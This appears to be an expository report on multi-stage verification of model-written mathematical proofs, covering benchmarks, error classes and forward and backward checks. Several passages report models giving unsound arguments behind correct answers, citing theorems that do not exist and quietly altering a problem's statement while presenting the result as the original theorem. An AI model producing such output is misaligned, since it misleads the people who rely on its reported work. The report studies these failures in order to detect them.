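# Multi-stage verification of model-generated mathematical solutions

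## What does it mean to verify a mathematical solution in stages?

Multi-stage verification uses separate checks to judge whether a mathematical solution written by a language model is correct, instead of having a single verifier read the whole solution once and return one verdict. For example, one check may follow the argument line by line, while another puts the conclusion back into the problem to see whether it fits. Researchers turned to such designs because models write solutions far faster than mathematicians can read them, and because a model that judges a whole solution at once passes many flawed ones.

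### Answers and arguments

Many school and competition problems end in a number or a short expression, so a teacher with an answer key, or a few lines of code, can mark a solution by checking only its last line. This check doesn't cover the argument, which can be wrong even when the answer is right.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, measured how often models reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. They collected solutions to 146 competition problems with definite final answers from two models (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1) and had mathematics graduate students read the reasoning. The answer was right on 80.1% of the problems, but the readers found the reasoning sound on only 39.7%. All thirteen correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems rested on unsound arguments. Developers trained both models by rewarding correct final answers, and newer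 models may well reason more carefully. The size of the gap may therefore differ for newer models, but checking final answers against an answer key would not reveal such a gap in any model.

A marker has to judge a proof by its argument. The problem already states the conclusion, as in "Prove that there are infinitely many primes", so there is no final answer to compare. For an open problem, there is also no known correct proof to compare with the new one, and often nobody knows whether the statement is true.

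Some open problems call for an object, such as a graph with certain properties, and a program can test any object a model offers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes two limits of this approach. The program is no help if no such object exists, and the program can be faulty. In July 2026, one collection of 50 open problems lost two because their programs would not reliably recognise correct solutions. The alternative is to have experts read the solutions, which is slow. In the second round of First Proof, a test of ten research problems, thirty expert referees read 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. The organisers would have to repeat that effort for every new system.

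A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof mechanically, but only after someone has written the statement and proof in its formal language. When an argument is in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier has to find the faults without a correct solution to compare it with. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that people can do this, and they train a model to do the same.

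### Verifiers, stages and their mistakes

A candidate solution is a model-written solution whose correctness is in question. A verifier is a model, a program or a combination of the two that judges the candidate solution. A stage is one check within a larger verifier, with its own question, input and verdict.

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a stage in its open-source system for writing and checking research-level proofs. The stage checks whether a proof establishes the statement that the user posed. Its input is the original problem and the finished proof, without the notes that the proof-writing model made. Any discrepancy between the statement in the problem and the one in the proof is an automatic failure. A separate check tests whether the individual steps are valid, and it runs only if this check and several others succeed.

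A verifier can err by accepting an invalid solution, which is a false acceptance, or by rejecting a valid one, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of invalid solutions that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of valid solutions that it rejects.

Research papers usually use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but not always with the same meanings. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an invalid proof that the verifier passes as a false positive. Guo and colleagues set out to detect flawed solutions, so "positive" in their paper means incorrect, and a false positive is a valid solution that the verifier flags. To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection" from here on.

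Reported error rates also use different denominators. An and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0 out of 17, because their verifier accepted 17 of the 214 proofs it examined and experts agreed with all 17 verdicts. This figure is the share of accepted proofs that are wrong, which can be very different from the false acceptance rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate solutions are valid, and that a verifier misjudges one in ten of the valid solutions and one in ten of the invalid ones. It accepts 45 valid solutions and 95 invalid ones. Its false acceptance rate is 10%, but about two thirds of the solutions it accepts are wrong.

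Both kinds of mistake also depend on how a study defines a valid proof. Kong and colleagues had experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones such as a slip in notation. When scoring verifiers, however, they treat a proof as correct only if it has neither, so they count accepting a proof with a small slip as a false acceptance. Shao and colleagues use three grades: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Error rates from studies that define validity differently are not directly comparable.

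### One equation and four faulty solutions

The small problem of finding all real x with √(x + 3) = x − 3 shows why one check does not replace another.

Squaring both sides of √(x + 3) = x − 3 gives x + 3 = x² − 6x + 9, which rearranges to (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0. Any solution must therefore be 1 or 6. At x = 6 both sides equal 3. At x = 1 the left side is 2 and the right side is −2, so 6 is the only solution.

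Here are four solutions that a marker should reject:

- Solution A squares both sides, finds 1 and 6, and answers {1, 6}.
- Solution B tries x = 6, sees that it works, answers 6 and stops.
- Solution C squares both sides but expands (x − 3)² as x² − 9. This leads to x² − x − 12 = 0, with roots 4 and −3. It discards −3, because x − 3 would be negative, and answers 4.
- Solution D treats x as an integer without saying so. It writes k for x − 3, obtains k(k − 1) = 6, and shows correctly that k = 3 is the only whole number from 0 upwards that fits. It answers 6.

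Five checks are available. An answer key gives the correct final answer, 6. Step-by-step reading, the simplest forward check, tests whether each line follows from the problem and the lines before it. Substitution, the simplest backward check, puts the final answer into the original equation. A completeness check looks for missing cases and arguments. Comparison with the problem statement, a kind of structural check, tests whether the solution establishes what the problem requires.

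| Check | A: answers {1, 6} | B: tries 6 and stops | C: wrong expansion | D: integers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Catches | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Step-by-step reading | Depends | Misses | Catches | Depends |
| Substitution into the constraints | Catches | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Completeness | Misses | Catches | Misses | Depends |
| Comparison with the problem statement | Misses | Depends | Misses | Catches |

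Comparing answers with the key misses B and D, the two solutions with the right answer. For this equation, substitution works as well as the key and doesn't require one, which makes such checks attractive for open problems. But it also misses B and D, because substituting 6 into the equation shows that 6 is a solution but doesn't rule out others.

The entries marked "depends" are those where the result depends on how the checker works. In Solution A, every line down to "x = 1 or x = 6" follows from the one before. The error is in the last step, which goes from "any solution is 1 or 6" to "1 and 6 are solutions". A reader who checks only the algebra will miss it, while one who considers whether the squaring can be undone will catch it. In Solution D, the steps are valid for integers, so the outcome depends on whether the reader checks them against the original problem or accepts the solution's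 restriction to integers. The completeness check depends on the same thing, because a reader will notice that the non-integer case is missing only if they remember that x was real. Solution B could also fail the comparison, because the problem is to find all solutions and B has found one.

Together, the substitution, completeness and comparison checks catch all four solutions without anyone reading the steps. But substitution catches C only because the incorrect expansion happened to produce a wrong number. Someone still has to follow the argument when two errors cancel, or when the conclusion is a theorem with nothing to substitute into.

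### Five classes of error

Kong and colleagues sort the errors in model-written proofs into ten types. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026), which examines proofs about route-planning algorithms, also lists ten types but groups the errors differently. Five broader classes are enough for deciding which checks a verifier needs.

An invalid step is a line that does not follow from what came before, such as the expansion in Solution C. Invalid steps include miscalculations, circular arguments, false statements of fact, and leaps that the writer justifies only with "clearly".

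A solution violates a constraint when its conclusion conflicts with a condition of the problem. Solution A concludes that x = 1, which would make a square root negative. The route-planning study lists this error as proofs that omit or contradict a given constraint.

Solution B has a missing case or argument. In research-level work, the missing part is often the hard part. An and colleagues tested QED without its rule that the prover must mark and fully work out the most difficult steps, using two probability problems that needed matching lower and upper bounds. The prover worked out the easier lower bound but only sketched the upper bound. Kong and colleagues give a subtler example, a proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. The proof shows that a shortest curve, if there is one, must be a circle, and concludes that the circle is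 shortest without showing that a shortest curve exists. Solution A has a similar gap, since its algebra narrows down the candidates and the writer takes them for solutions.

Solution D has changed the problem. An and colleagues saw models alter a quantifier, strengthen an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove a special case, and present the result as the original theorem. The proof of the altered statement may be flawless. The change can also be small. In an example from Kong and colleagues, the solution has x > M where the problem has |x| > M, which leaves out the behavior as x goes to minus infinity. Sometimes the original statement is unclear. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the first AI proof for that problem settled one version of a vaguely worded question, and it was not clear at the time whether Paul Erdős had intended that version.

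None of the four solutions relies on a false or misapplied source, but Solution A would if it cited a "theorem" that squaring an equation never changes its solutions. An and colleagues found that models invent theorem numbers, credit results to the wrong papers and cite statements that the source does not contain. A real theorem can also lead to a false conclusion when its conditions do not hold.

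Some errors fit more than one class. Solution A, for instance, could also be classed as an invalid step, because its last inference goes in the wrong direction. The frequency of each class also changes with the strength of the model. Among 94 failed proofs by GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, Kong and colleagues count 14 that misread the problem and 27 that set out to prove the wrong thing, for instance by declaring a true statement false. Only one failed mainly because of a computational error. Among 177 failures of a much weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, 11 were computational and 41 were unjustified leaps. An automatic verifier determined which proofs had failed, so these counts under-represent any errors it tends to miss. They still suggest that checking a strong model's arithmetic will find few errors, and that it is worth checking separately whether the model read the problem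 correctly.

### From outcome verifiers to written verdicts

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model to estimate the probability that a solution to a grade-school problem is correct. They labelled the training solutions by final answer alone, and acknowledged that this counts some flawed reasoning as correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label about 800,000 individual steps, and scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions with this step-level verifier gave 72.9% correct answers, against 63.8% with a verifier trained on outcomes. Both kinds of verifier return only numbers, whereas Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained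 models to write out their reasoning before a final yes or no. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, but the solution includes only $10 for both. A verifier that returned only a score rated this solution 0.999 out of 1, while the verifier that reasoned in writing identified the mistake and gave it 0.0015. Written reasoning also made it practical to ask a verifier a specific question and to inspect the reasons for its verdict, and staged designs rely on both.

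### What a verdict is for

The oldest use of a verifier is choosing among candidate solutions. In best-of-N, a model writes N solutions to the same problem, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A false rejection does little harm as long as another valid candidate scores well. But if a false acceptance gets the highest score, the system returns an invalid solution, and a larger N gives this more chances to happen. Cobbe and colleagues found that results improved up to about 400 candidates and then declined, which they attributed to invalid solutions that the verifier scored highly.

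Verdicts can also guide revision. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the verifier writes a critique, the solver receives it together with the earlier drafts, and the cycle repeats until the answer is right or a stopping rule applies. A bare "incorrect" is of little use here because it doesn't locate the error. An objection to a correct step may also lead the solver to spoil a valid proof.

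When a mathematician will read the output, the verifier serves as a filter. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. The system's own verifier cut these to 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that people could definitely mark right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the problem as Erdős had meant it. The filter saved its users from reading hundreds of responses but still left them with about two bad solutions for every good one, even if every technically correct solution counts as good. False rejections are harder to notice here, because people do not go on to read the solutions that the filter removes.

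Finally, a verdict can serve as a training signal. Shao and colleagues use their verifier's grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 as the reward for the model that writes the proofs. Every false acceptance then rewards a flawed proof, and the model becomes more likely to write others like it.

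## What does a single verifier miss, and why?

How often a single verifier accepts a flawed proof depends largely on which model does the checking and how advanced the mathematics is. The best measurements come from solutions that experts have graded, mostly to competition problems.

### Scores on competition proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions in separate steps, and the researchers kept 200 solutions. Annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. They marked a step incorrect if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without proper justification. By this standard, 42% of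 the steps were incorrect. A solution counted as valid only if every step was correct.

The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid solutions that the verifier accepts and the share of invalid ones that it rejects. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 89.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 78.2% and GPT-4.1 58.9%. The paper also gives the harmonic mean of the two shares, which is low when either share is low. Together, the two scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted nearly all the valid solutions and about 80% of the invalid ones. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern across the weaker models, which marked almost every step as correct. Locating an error was harder than detecting one, and GPT-5's balanced accuracy fell to 70.6% when it had to name the first incorrect step.

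*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six models on 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. Thirteen judges, who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. On 292 proofs set aside for testing verifiers, a single call to GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, while a single call to GPT-4.1 agreed 61.4% of the time. Only 36% of these proofs were correct, so rejecting every proof would have matched the human verdict about 64% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did.

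Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report much lower scores in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. The grading part of their test suite, IMO-Bench, contains 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, each with a human mark from 0 to 7. Models saw only the problem and the solution, and graded the solution as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. In November 2025 the best model, o3, matched the human grade 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%. Guessing among the four grades would give about 25%.

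Choosing among four grades takes finer judgement than answering yes or no, which accounts for some of the difference. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, asked GPT-5-mini only whether each of the 1,000 solutions was correct, and counted a solution as valid only if it had full marks. GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the valid solutions. The harmonic mean of that rate and its rejection rate for invalid solutions was 0.768, which implies that it rejected only about two thirds of the invalid ones. Some of the invalid solutions had lost just one point.

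High correlations with human marks can hide such mistakes. Luong and colleagues also built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it reference solutions and marking guidelines. Its average marks for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.93 or higher. The grader still missed some high-level logical errors and penalised some valid but unconventional solutions, but averaging over 30 problems cancels many individual errors.

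Results also vary with the source of the proofs. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 238 proofs, some of which were made by rewriting a reference solution or filling in steps removed from one. DeepSeek V3.1 judged 69.6% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 74.5% and GPT-5-mini 74.6%, compared with the 59% that accepting every proof would have scored.

### Right answers with unsound reasoning

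Of the 117 correct final answers in the study by Guo and colleagues, 59 rested on unsound reasoning.

The graduate students who read the solutions also identified the main error in each flawed one across the whole dataset, which includes proofs and solutions with wrong answers. Logical fallacies made up 59.8% of these errors and guessing 34.1%. A typical guess states a pattern found in a few examples as a general result. Circular arguments, mishandled inequalities and miscalculations made up the remaining 6% or so.

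Some models give right answers with flawed arguments more often than others. Dekoninck and colleagues found that, on problems with final answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% when they also required a valid proof. o3's score fell by almost 30%, though it had found about as many right answers.

### Errors in research-level proofs

Competition problems rarely depend on recent literature, and their solutions are short. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides known errors on harder problems, through the referee reports from First Proof's second round. The problems came from the contributors' own research, and each had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Between 28 May and 1 June 2026, the organisers ran four systems on them: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic programs that make many calls to such models. The editors rated 17 of the 39 solutions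 essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions, and judged that the other 22 needed major revisions or deserved rejection.

The referees repeatedly found that solutions treated routine parts in detail and passed quickly over the hardest step. For one geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, citing an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. That paper contains no such theorem. For a problem about random processes, the model cited a real result but claimed that it holds everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, which allows a negligible set of exceptions. The problem's main difficulty lay in those exceptions, and Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. Referees flagged wrong, unsupportive or invented citations in at least a dozen solutions, although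 the academic programs had tried to check their citations.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, turned these referee reports into a test for verifiers. They excluded one system whose proofs contained very many errors and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, leaving three correct proofs and 13 flawed ones with 24 distinct errors. A verifier got credit only if it explained both where an error was and what was wrong. GPT-5.5, reading each whole proof at high reasoning effort, found 54% of the errors in one run, and 76% of its objections matched an error the referees had reported. Unlike a plain single verifier, it could search the web and had help from a preliminary call that compared the proof's theorem with the problem. The sample is small, and another model decided which objections matched. Even so, the result is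 far from GPT-5's scores on competition proofs.

These figures describe models from the middle of 2026, and proof-writing systems have improved since. First Proof released its third batch on 14 October 2026. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, and ProofCouncil, an academic program from the second batch, solved nine. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling results from the two batches, because both the problems and the marking changed. In the third batch, an incorrect solution could score below zero while a blank one scored zero, so the marking accounted for the time readers lose on a wrong proof. A newer model may also be a better verifier than GPT-5.5, but better solutions aren't direct evidence of that.

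### Proposed causes

One proposed cause is that a verifier can accept a faulty step because the argument sounds plausible. Pandit and colleagues describe a proof in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at one point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. This is an elementary mistake, since x² and 2x are equal at x = 2 but are different polynomials. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the error. It also accepted an argument by cases that omitted a case. Verifiers also seldom get a warning that a proof is flawed. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and the model acknowledged that it could not solve the problem in only 114 of them.

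Verifiers seem to accept by default. Huang and colleagues found that strong and weak models accept valid proofs at similar rates and differ mainly in how many errors they find. But this doesn't show that persuasive writing is the cause, since a verifier that can't find an error would also accept the proof. A direct test would put the same error into a polished proof and a clumsy one. The closest evidence is work by Dang and colleagues, which Barkallah and colleagues summarise. A grader kept missing a basic mistake in a family of candidate proofs, and the remedy was to check lemmas separately in a fresh context. This suggests that the surrounding argument affects whether the grader finds the mistake, but not that the argument's fluency is the reason.

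A single verifier also has to do several different jobs in one reading, such as following the algebra, looking for missing cases and remembering what the problem asked. Guo and colleagues measured how well models identified flawed solutions, using a score that combines the share of flawed solutions found with the share of rejections that were correct. When they added a list of error types to the instructions for a single call, QwQ-32B's score rose from 52.9% to 66.7%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 75.9% to 82.8%. For three of the four models, adding the list helped more than checking each step in a separate call without the list.

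The result fits a simpler explanation, that "is this correct?" gives the model too little guidance. If the main problem were too many jobs in one call, a longer list of things to look for should have made the results worse. Pandit and colleagues found something similar within a single call. When they asked for a label on every step, instead of just the number of the first incorrect step, Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy at locating that step rose from 52.5% to 66.1%. They suggest that labelling makes a model inspect each step more closely, though several weaker models did worse by the harmonic mean. Neither experiment isolates the effect of divided attention, which would require asking the same list of questions both in a single call and in separate calls.

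Researchers have paid more attention to the effect of long inputs. Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each proof or paper and counted an error as found if any run reported it. The model found around 90% of the incorrect steps in Hard2Verify, but missed roughly 40% of the errors in 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected those specific errors. The papers are longer and their mathematics is harder, so the comparison can't separate the effects of length and difficulty. Unclear writing also seems to cause some of the misses. When a model first rewrote each competition proof with explicit premises and conclusions, a single call on the whole rewritten proof did better than one on the original.

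Guo and colleagues scored single calls separately on solutions with more than nine steps. o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse on these long solutions than on the whole dataset, while QwQ-32B did equally well and Qwen3-32B did better. About three quarters of the solutions had seven steps or fewer, so few were long and the scores on them are noisy. They don't show a general decline with length.

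Dekoninck and colleagues tested directly for shared blind spots by having four models judge their own and one another's proofs. The model o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of those by the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91.6% of o3's proofs, so they were not simply hard to judge, but it was right about only 79.4% of its own. Three of the four models did worst on their own proofs, while Qwen3-235B did best on its own.

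Hard2Verify reports more mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of incorrect steps in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, which suggests that those errors were hard for any verifier to catch. All three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, were best at catching errors in Claude's solutions. The evidence supports using a different model as the verifier, but that model may still miss the same errors.

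Lack of outside knowledge is the most natural explanation for the citation errors in First Proof. The text of a proof doesn't show whether a quoted theorem is actually in the cited paper. In a probability problem, two systems based their proofs on lemmas that were not in the sources they cited. The referees noted that a slightly weaker form of one of these lemmas would imply a version of an open conjecture. A specialist would suspect such a lemma at once, but to a verifier without knowledge of the conjecture, it would look like an ordinary inequality with a reference.

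This explanation remains largely untested. GPT-5.5 had web access and instructions to check cited results when it found 54% of the First Proof errors, but Barkallah and colleagues do not report a matching run without them. Dekoninck and colleagues instead gave verifiers the reference solution. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 2.7 points, and the gains for other models were small and not statistically significant. For competition proofs, knowing a correct solution does little to help a verifier find the error in a different one. This may not hold for research proofs that rely on specialist papers.

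### What strong verifiers already catch

On competition mathematics, the best single verifiers are about as accurate as human markers. Dekoninck and colleagues had two human judges mark about a tenth of their corpus, and the judges agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdicts 89.3% of the time. If the judges' mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. If GPT-5's mistakes were also independent of theirs, its true accuracy would be about 94%.

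Some apparent mistakes by strong verifiers are mistakes in the labels. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases in which a verifier had rejected a solution that human graders gave full marks. In 20 such rejections, GPT-5 found a critical error that the graders had missed in nine cases, objected to minor faults in nine and had no valid objection in two. Gemini 3 Pro Preview found a critical error in eight of ten. The much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B was wrong in 18 of 20. These results show that test scores can understate how well a strong model recognises errors. They don't measure what a single call finds, because the rejections came from a procedure that makes several calls for each proof.

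More reasoning within a single call also helps. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high increased its harmonic-mean score on individual steps from 61.5% to 74.6%. A staged design should therefore be compared with a single call to a strong model at high reasoning effort. A design that only catches ordinary algebraic slips adds little to that baseline.

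The reason to add more stages is that such a model still misses errors. In the First Proof test it missed nearly half of them. Barkallah and colleagues counted an error as found if any run objected to it, yet the share that GPT-5.5 found barely rose as they added runs. This is limited evidence because the test had only 24 errors, but it suggests that another reading with the same instructions will seldom find what the first one missed.

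## What do forward and backward checks each catch?

If the first check follows the argument forward, a second check can differ by working backward, testing the answer against the problem.

### The logic of each direction

If every step in a solution follows from the problem and the earlier steps, the conclusion must be true. A wrong answer therefore means that at least one step is faulty, and a reader who never made mistakes would find that step with a forward check alone. The same reader would also catch faulty arguments that happen to reach the right answer.

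A backward check can't establish as much as a forward check, even if the checker makes no mistakes. It can prove an answer wrong, but an answer that meets every condition may still rest on a faulty or incomplete argument, as in Solution B to the earlier equation √(x + 3) = x − 3.

Backward checks are useful because verifiers make mistakes. A verifier checking a thirty-step solution forward can miss an error at any step. Substituting the answer back into the problem may take only one line, however long the solution is, and the verifier can do it without reading an argument that might mislead it.

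A proof often has no answer to substitute back into the problem, but a verifier can still work backward from the theorem by asking which claims it depends on and whether the solution proves each of them. This check is less independent than substitution because the verifier is reading the same argument in reverse.

### Early backward checks

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, sample several answers from a model. For each answer, they hide a number in the original problem, add the answer as a known condition, and ask the model to recover the hidden number. They choose the answer that leads to the most correct recoveries.

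On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the backward check raised the accuracy of an early OpenAI model from 60.8% to 65.1%. A majority vote among sampled answers reached 78.0% without the check, and adding it raised that only to 78.3%.

The backward check also depends on which number it hides. In one problem, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday at $13 an hour, and the question is how much she earns over the weekend. The right answer, $169, doesn't depend on the Friday hours, so a check that hides them can't recover them from the answer. Weng and colleagues therefore hide each number in turn instead of picking one at random.

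*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) combined a similar check with voting. In one problem, the model had to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. Of 40 sampled solutions, 24 gave 23 and only 16 gave the right answer, 21. The backward check hid the 69 and had the model try to recover it from each answer. The model recovered 69 in all ten attempts when given 21, but got 75 every time when given 23, because 23 + 25 + 27 = 75.

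The final score is the geometric mean of an answer's share of the votes and its share of the correct recoveries. The answer 21 scores √(0.4 × 1), or about 0.63, and 23 scores almost zero. The "forward" part of this method only counts votes and doesn't check the steps of any solution, so we can't tell from the results what a forward check would have caught.

*RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) works backward from the whole solution instead of the answer. A model reconstructs the problem from the solution, and the method then compares the conditions of the reconstructed and original problems. In one example, each box on a truck weighs 15 pounds in the original problem, but the solution uses 16. The comparison is meant to expose such a change.

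The comparison improved accuracy only when the model made it in small parts. ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.0% to 82.0% when the model compared the conditions one at a time and then revised its solutions, but fell to 74.2% when it compared the two problems as a whole.

Xue and colleagues also sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by hand and counted how often their method found the cause:

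| Type of error | Wrong answers | Cause found |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 6 | 5 |
| Invented or altered a condition | 31 | 16 |
| Misread the question | 8 | 5 |
| Other, such as computation or logic | 55 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is unsurprising because a solution that multiplies two numbers incorrectly still uses the right numbers, so the reconstructed problem matches the original. Substituting the answer into the problem could catch the miscalculation, because it tests the result. The errors that a backward check can find therefore depend on whether it starts from the answer or from the text of the solution. All 100 answers were wrong, so the count doesn't measure how often the method flags correct solutions.

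### How Agentic Verifier works

Agentic Verifier, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentV-RL* in April 2026, runs a check in each direction. One small model, Qwen3-4B, acts as both the forward agent and the backward agent, after training for the task. Each agent receives the problem and the whole solution, and works in three phases:

1. In the planning phase, the agent breaks the solution into parts and lists what it will check. Its instructions forbid it to calculate anything or judge the solution yet.
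2. In the validation phase, the agent works through the list one item at a time. It can write short Python programs and read their output, with at most three such calls per solution. It stops when it has checked every item or found a clear error.
3. In the verdict phase, the agent reviews its findings and answers true or false. It may answer true only if every item passed and the review reveals no new problem.

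The agents differ in their opening instructions and in how they plan. The forward agent follows the order of the solution and checks whether each step justifies the next. The backward agent starts from the final answer, works out which earlier statements must hold for it to be correct, and checks whether the problem and established facts support them. Under its instructions, it also looks for hidden assumptions and considers whether operations can be reversed. Reversibility matters for Solution A, which squared both sides and accepted both resulting values.

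Each agent's score is the probability that the model assigns to "true". The system averages the two scores to choose among solutions, and treats a solution as needing revision unless both agents accept it.

Zhang and colleagues call the forward check a test of sufficiency and the backward check a test of necessity. Both words can describe the same implication, since if P implies Q, then P is sufficient for Q and Q is necessary for P. The labels fit because the forward agent checks whether one step is sufficient for the next, and the backward agent checks whether the answer meets conditions that any correct answer must meet.

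The labels "sufficiency" for forward checks and "necessity" for backward checks can mislead when the task is to solve an equation. A forward check of the derivation for √(x + 3) = x − 3 confirms that each line is sufficient for the next, but the result, that x must be 1 or 6, is a necessary condition on x. Substituting x = 6 into the original equation is a backward check, but it tests whether that value is sufficient to make the equation true.

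### Two worked cases

*AgentV-RL* includes a worked case for each agent. In the backward case, the task is to find a + b, given that the product of 3t² + 5t + a and 4t² + bt − 2 is 12t⁴ + 26t³ − 8t² − 16t + 6. The candidate solution expands the product, compares coefficients, and concludes that a = −3 and b = 11/2, so a + b = 5/2.

Substituting these values back reveals the error. The coefficient of t³ in the product is 3b + 20, which must equal 26, but b = 11/2 makes it 36.5. The correct value is b = 2, which gives a + b = −1.

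The backward agent took a longer route, first expanding the product again by hand and in Python. It found that the solution had the wrong coefficients for t² and t, then noted that the solution's equations didn't follow from the correct expansion. It didn't substitute b = 11/2 into 3b + 20 = 26 until its third step. It never mentioned that, with a = −3, the solution's own equation for the coefficient of t gives b = 8, not 11/2.

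A forward check would also have caught the faulty expansion, which is the first line of the solution, so this case isn't an example of an error that only a backward check can find.

The forward case has the opposite problem. The equation x¹⁰ + (13x − 1)¹⁰ = 0 has ten complex roots in five conjugate pairs, r and r̄. The task is to sum 1/(r r̄) over the five pairs, and the candidate solution gives 0.

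The forward agent tested the claim that if r is a root, then 1/(13r) is also a root. Substitution showed that this holds only under an extra condition on r that the equation doesn't imply. The agent also tested the claim that the roots add up to 0, and found from the coefficients that their sum is 10·13⁹/(1 + 13¹⁰). It correctly rejected the solution.

A backward check could have rejected this solution in one line from its answer alone, without examining either claim about the roots. The product r r̄ is the squared distance of r from zero, so it is positive for every root, and five positive numbers can't add up to 0. The correct total is 850. Both cases illustrate how the agents work, but a check in either direction could have caught either error.

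### Results for choosing and revising solutions

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four sets of problems with definite final answers: GSM8K, MATH500 (competition problems), Gaokao2023 (problems from China's university entrance exam), and AIME24 (30 problems from an American invitational competition). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 128 candidate solutions for each problem, and every verifier chose from the same 128. The table shows how often the chosen solution had the right answer.

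| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Verifier | 79.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, single call | 72.4% | 92.2% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores each step | 70.2% | 95.4% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scores the whole solution | 55.4% | 91.5% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, scores the whole solution | 53.8% | 87.6% | 39.7% | 36.7% |

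The paper's abstract reports a gain of 25.2%, which is Agentic Verifier's lead in percentage points over Skywork-V2-Llama-8B on MATH500. This is a weak comparison. INF-ORM, which also scores whole solutions, did slightly better than Skywork. The best step-level model was only 8.8 points behind Agentic Verifier on MATH500 and beat it by 2.1 points on GSM8K. On AIME24, Agentic Verifier led the step-level model by only two problems, 16 to 14.

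The single call to Qwen3-4B is the most informative baseline because Agentic Verifier starts from the same model. Agentic Verifier scored 6.6 points higher on MATH500 and about 1 point higher on GSM8K.

In a second experiment, a verifier criticised a solution and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revised it, for up to three rounds. On MATH500, accuracy after three rounds was 89.8% with Agentic Verifier, 85.8% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 84.8% with the untrained Qwen3-4B. In the first round, Agentic Verifier's feedback led to corrections on 41.6% of all problems and made a correct answer wrong on only 0.6%.

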